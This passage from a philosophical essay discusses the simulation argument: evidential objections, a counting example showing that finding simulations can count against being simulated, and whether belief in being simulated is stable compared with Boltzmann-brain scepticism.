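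Thomas worries more about the condition that I have no other relevant evidence. If we are unsimulated, we seem to know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, whereas most simulators would probably fake the empty parts. If our evidence is what we know, as Williamson holds, we would then have evidence against being in a simulation. Thomas tentatively replies that appearances already make it likely that we are in a simulation, and that this may prevent us from knowing that the universe is as empty as it looks.

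He also denies that finding simulations would necessarily make it more likely that we are in one. Suppose an original world runs 100 simulations, each of which runs another 100 that run none. Only 100 of the 10,100 simulated worlds contain simulations, so a simulated person has about a 1 per cent chance of living in a world that does, while an unsimulated person is certain to. In this example, finding simulations would therefore be evidence against being in one.

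### Can the belief last?

Suppose someone nevertheless comes to believe, because of computer science, that she is in a simulation. Schwarz grants that her belief may be stable, although he thinks it is false. If Chalmers is right that simulated tables and trees are real, a simulated person can learn a lot about how the things around her work, including computers. She may discover that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones, and then infer that there is a hidden computer, in the way Schwarz suggested on Chalmers's behalf. This conclusion gives her no reason to distrust the discoveries that led her to it.

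Her belief is in a better position than the belief that one is a Boltzmann brain, since a Boltzmann brain never made the discoveries it seems to remember. But a stable belief can still be improbable, and Schwarz continues to give hers a very low starting credence.

Chalmers accepts Carroll's argument that belief in being a Boltzmann brain is unstable, yet takes simulations seriously. Godfrey-Smith doubts that the two cases differ this much. Simulators could falsify our memories too, he says, like the aliens in the film *Dark City*, who regularly rearrange a whole city's memories. If Carroll's argument works against Boltzmann brains, then it also works against simulations, but Godfrey-Smith thinks it works against neither. Once physics has given us a reason to doubt our memories, he sees no way to reject the physics and return to our original confidence.

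His comparison is fair for *Dark City*, but not for a simulation that has run continuously since before we were born. In that kind of simulation, someone who remembers a chemistry lesson did attend one, and what she learned is true of the chemicals around her. She can go on trusting her memory, with some reservations, if she thinks nine out of ten simulated people are in her position. But if she comes to think that most simulators falsify memories, she can no longer rely on the computer science that persuaded her simulators exist.
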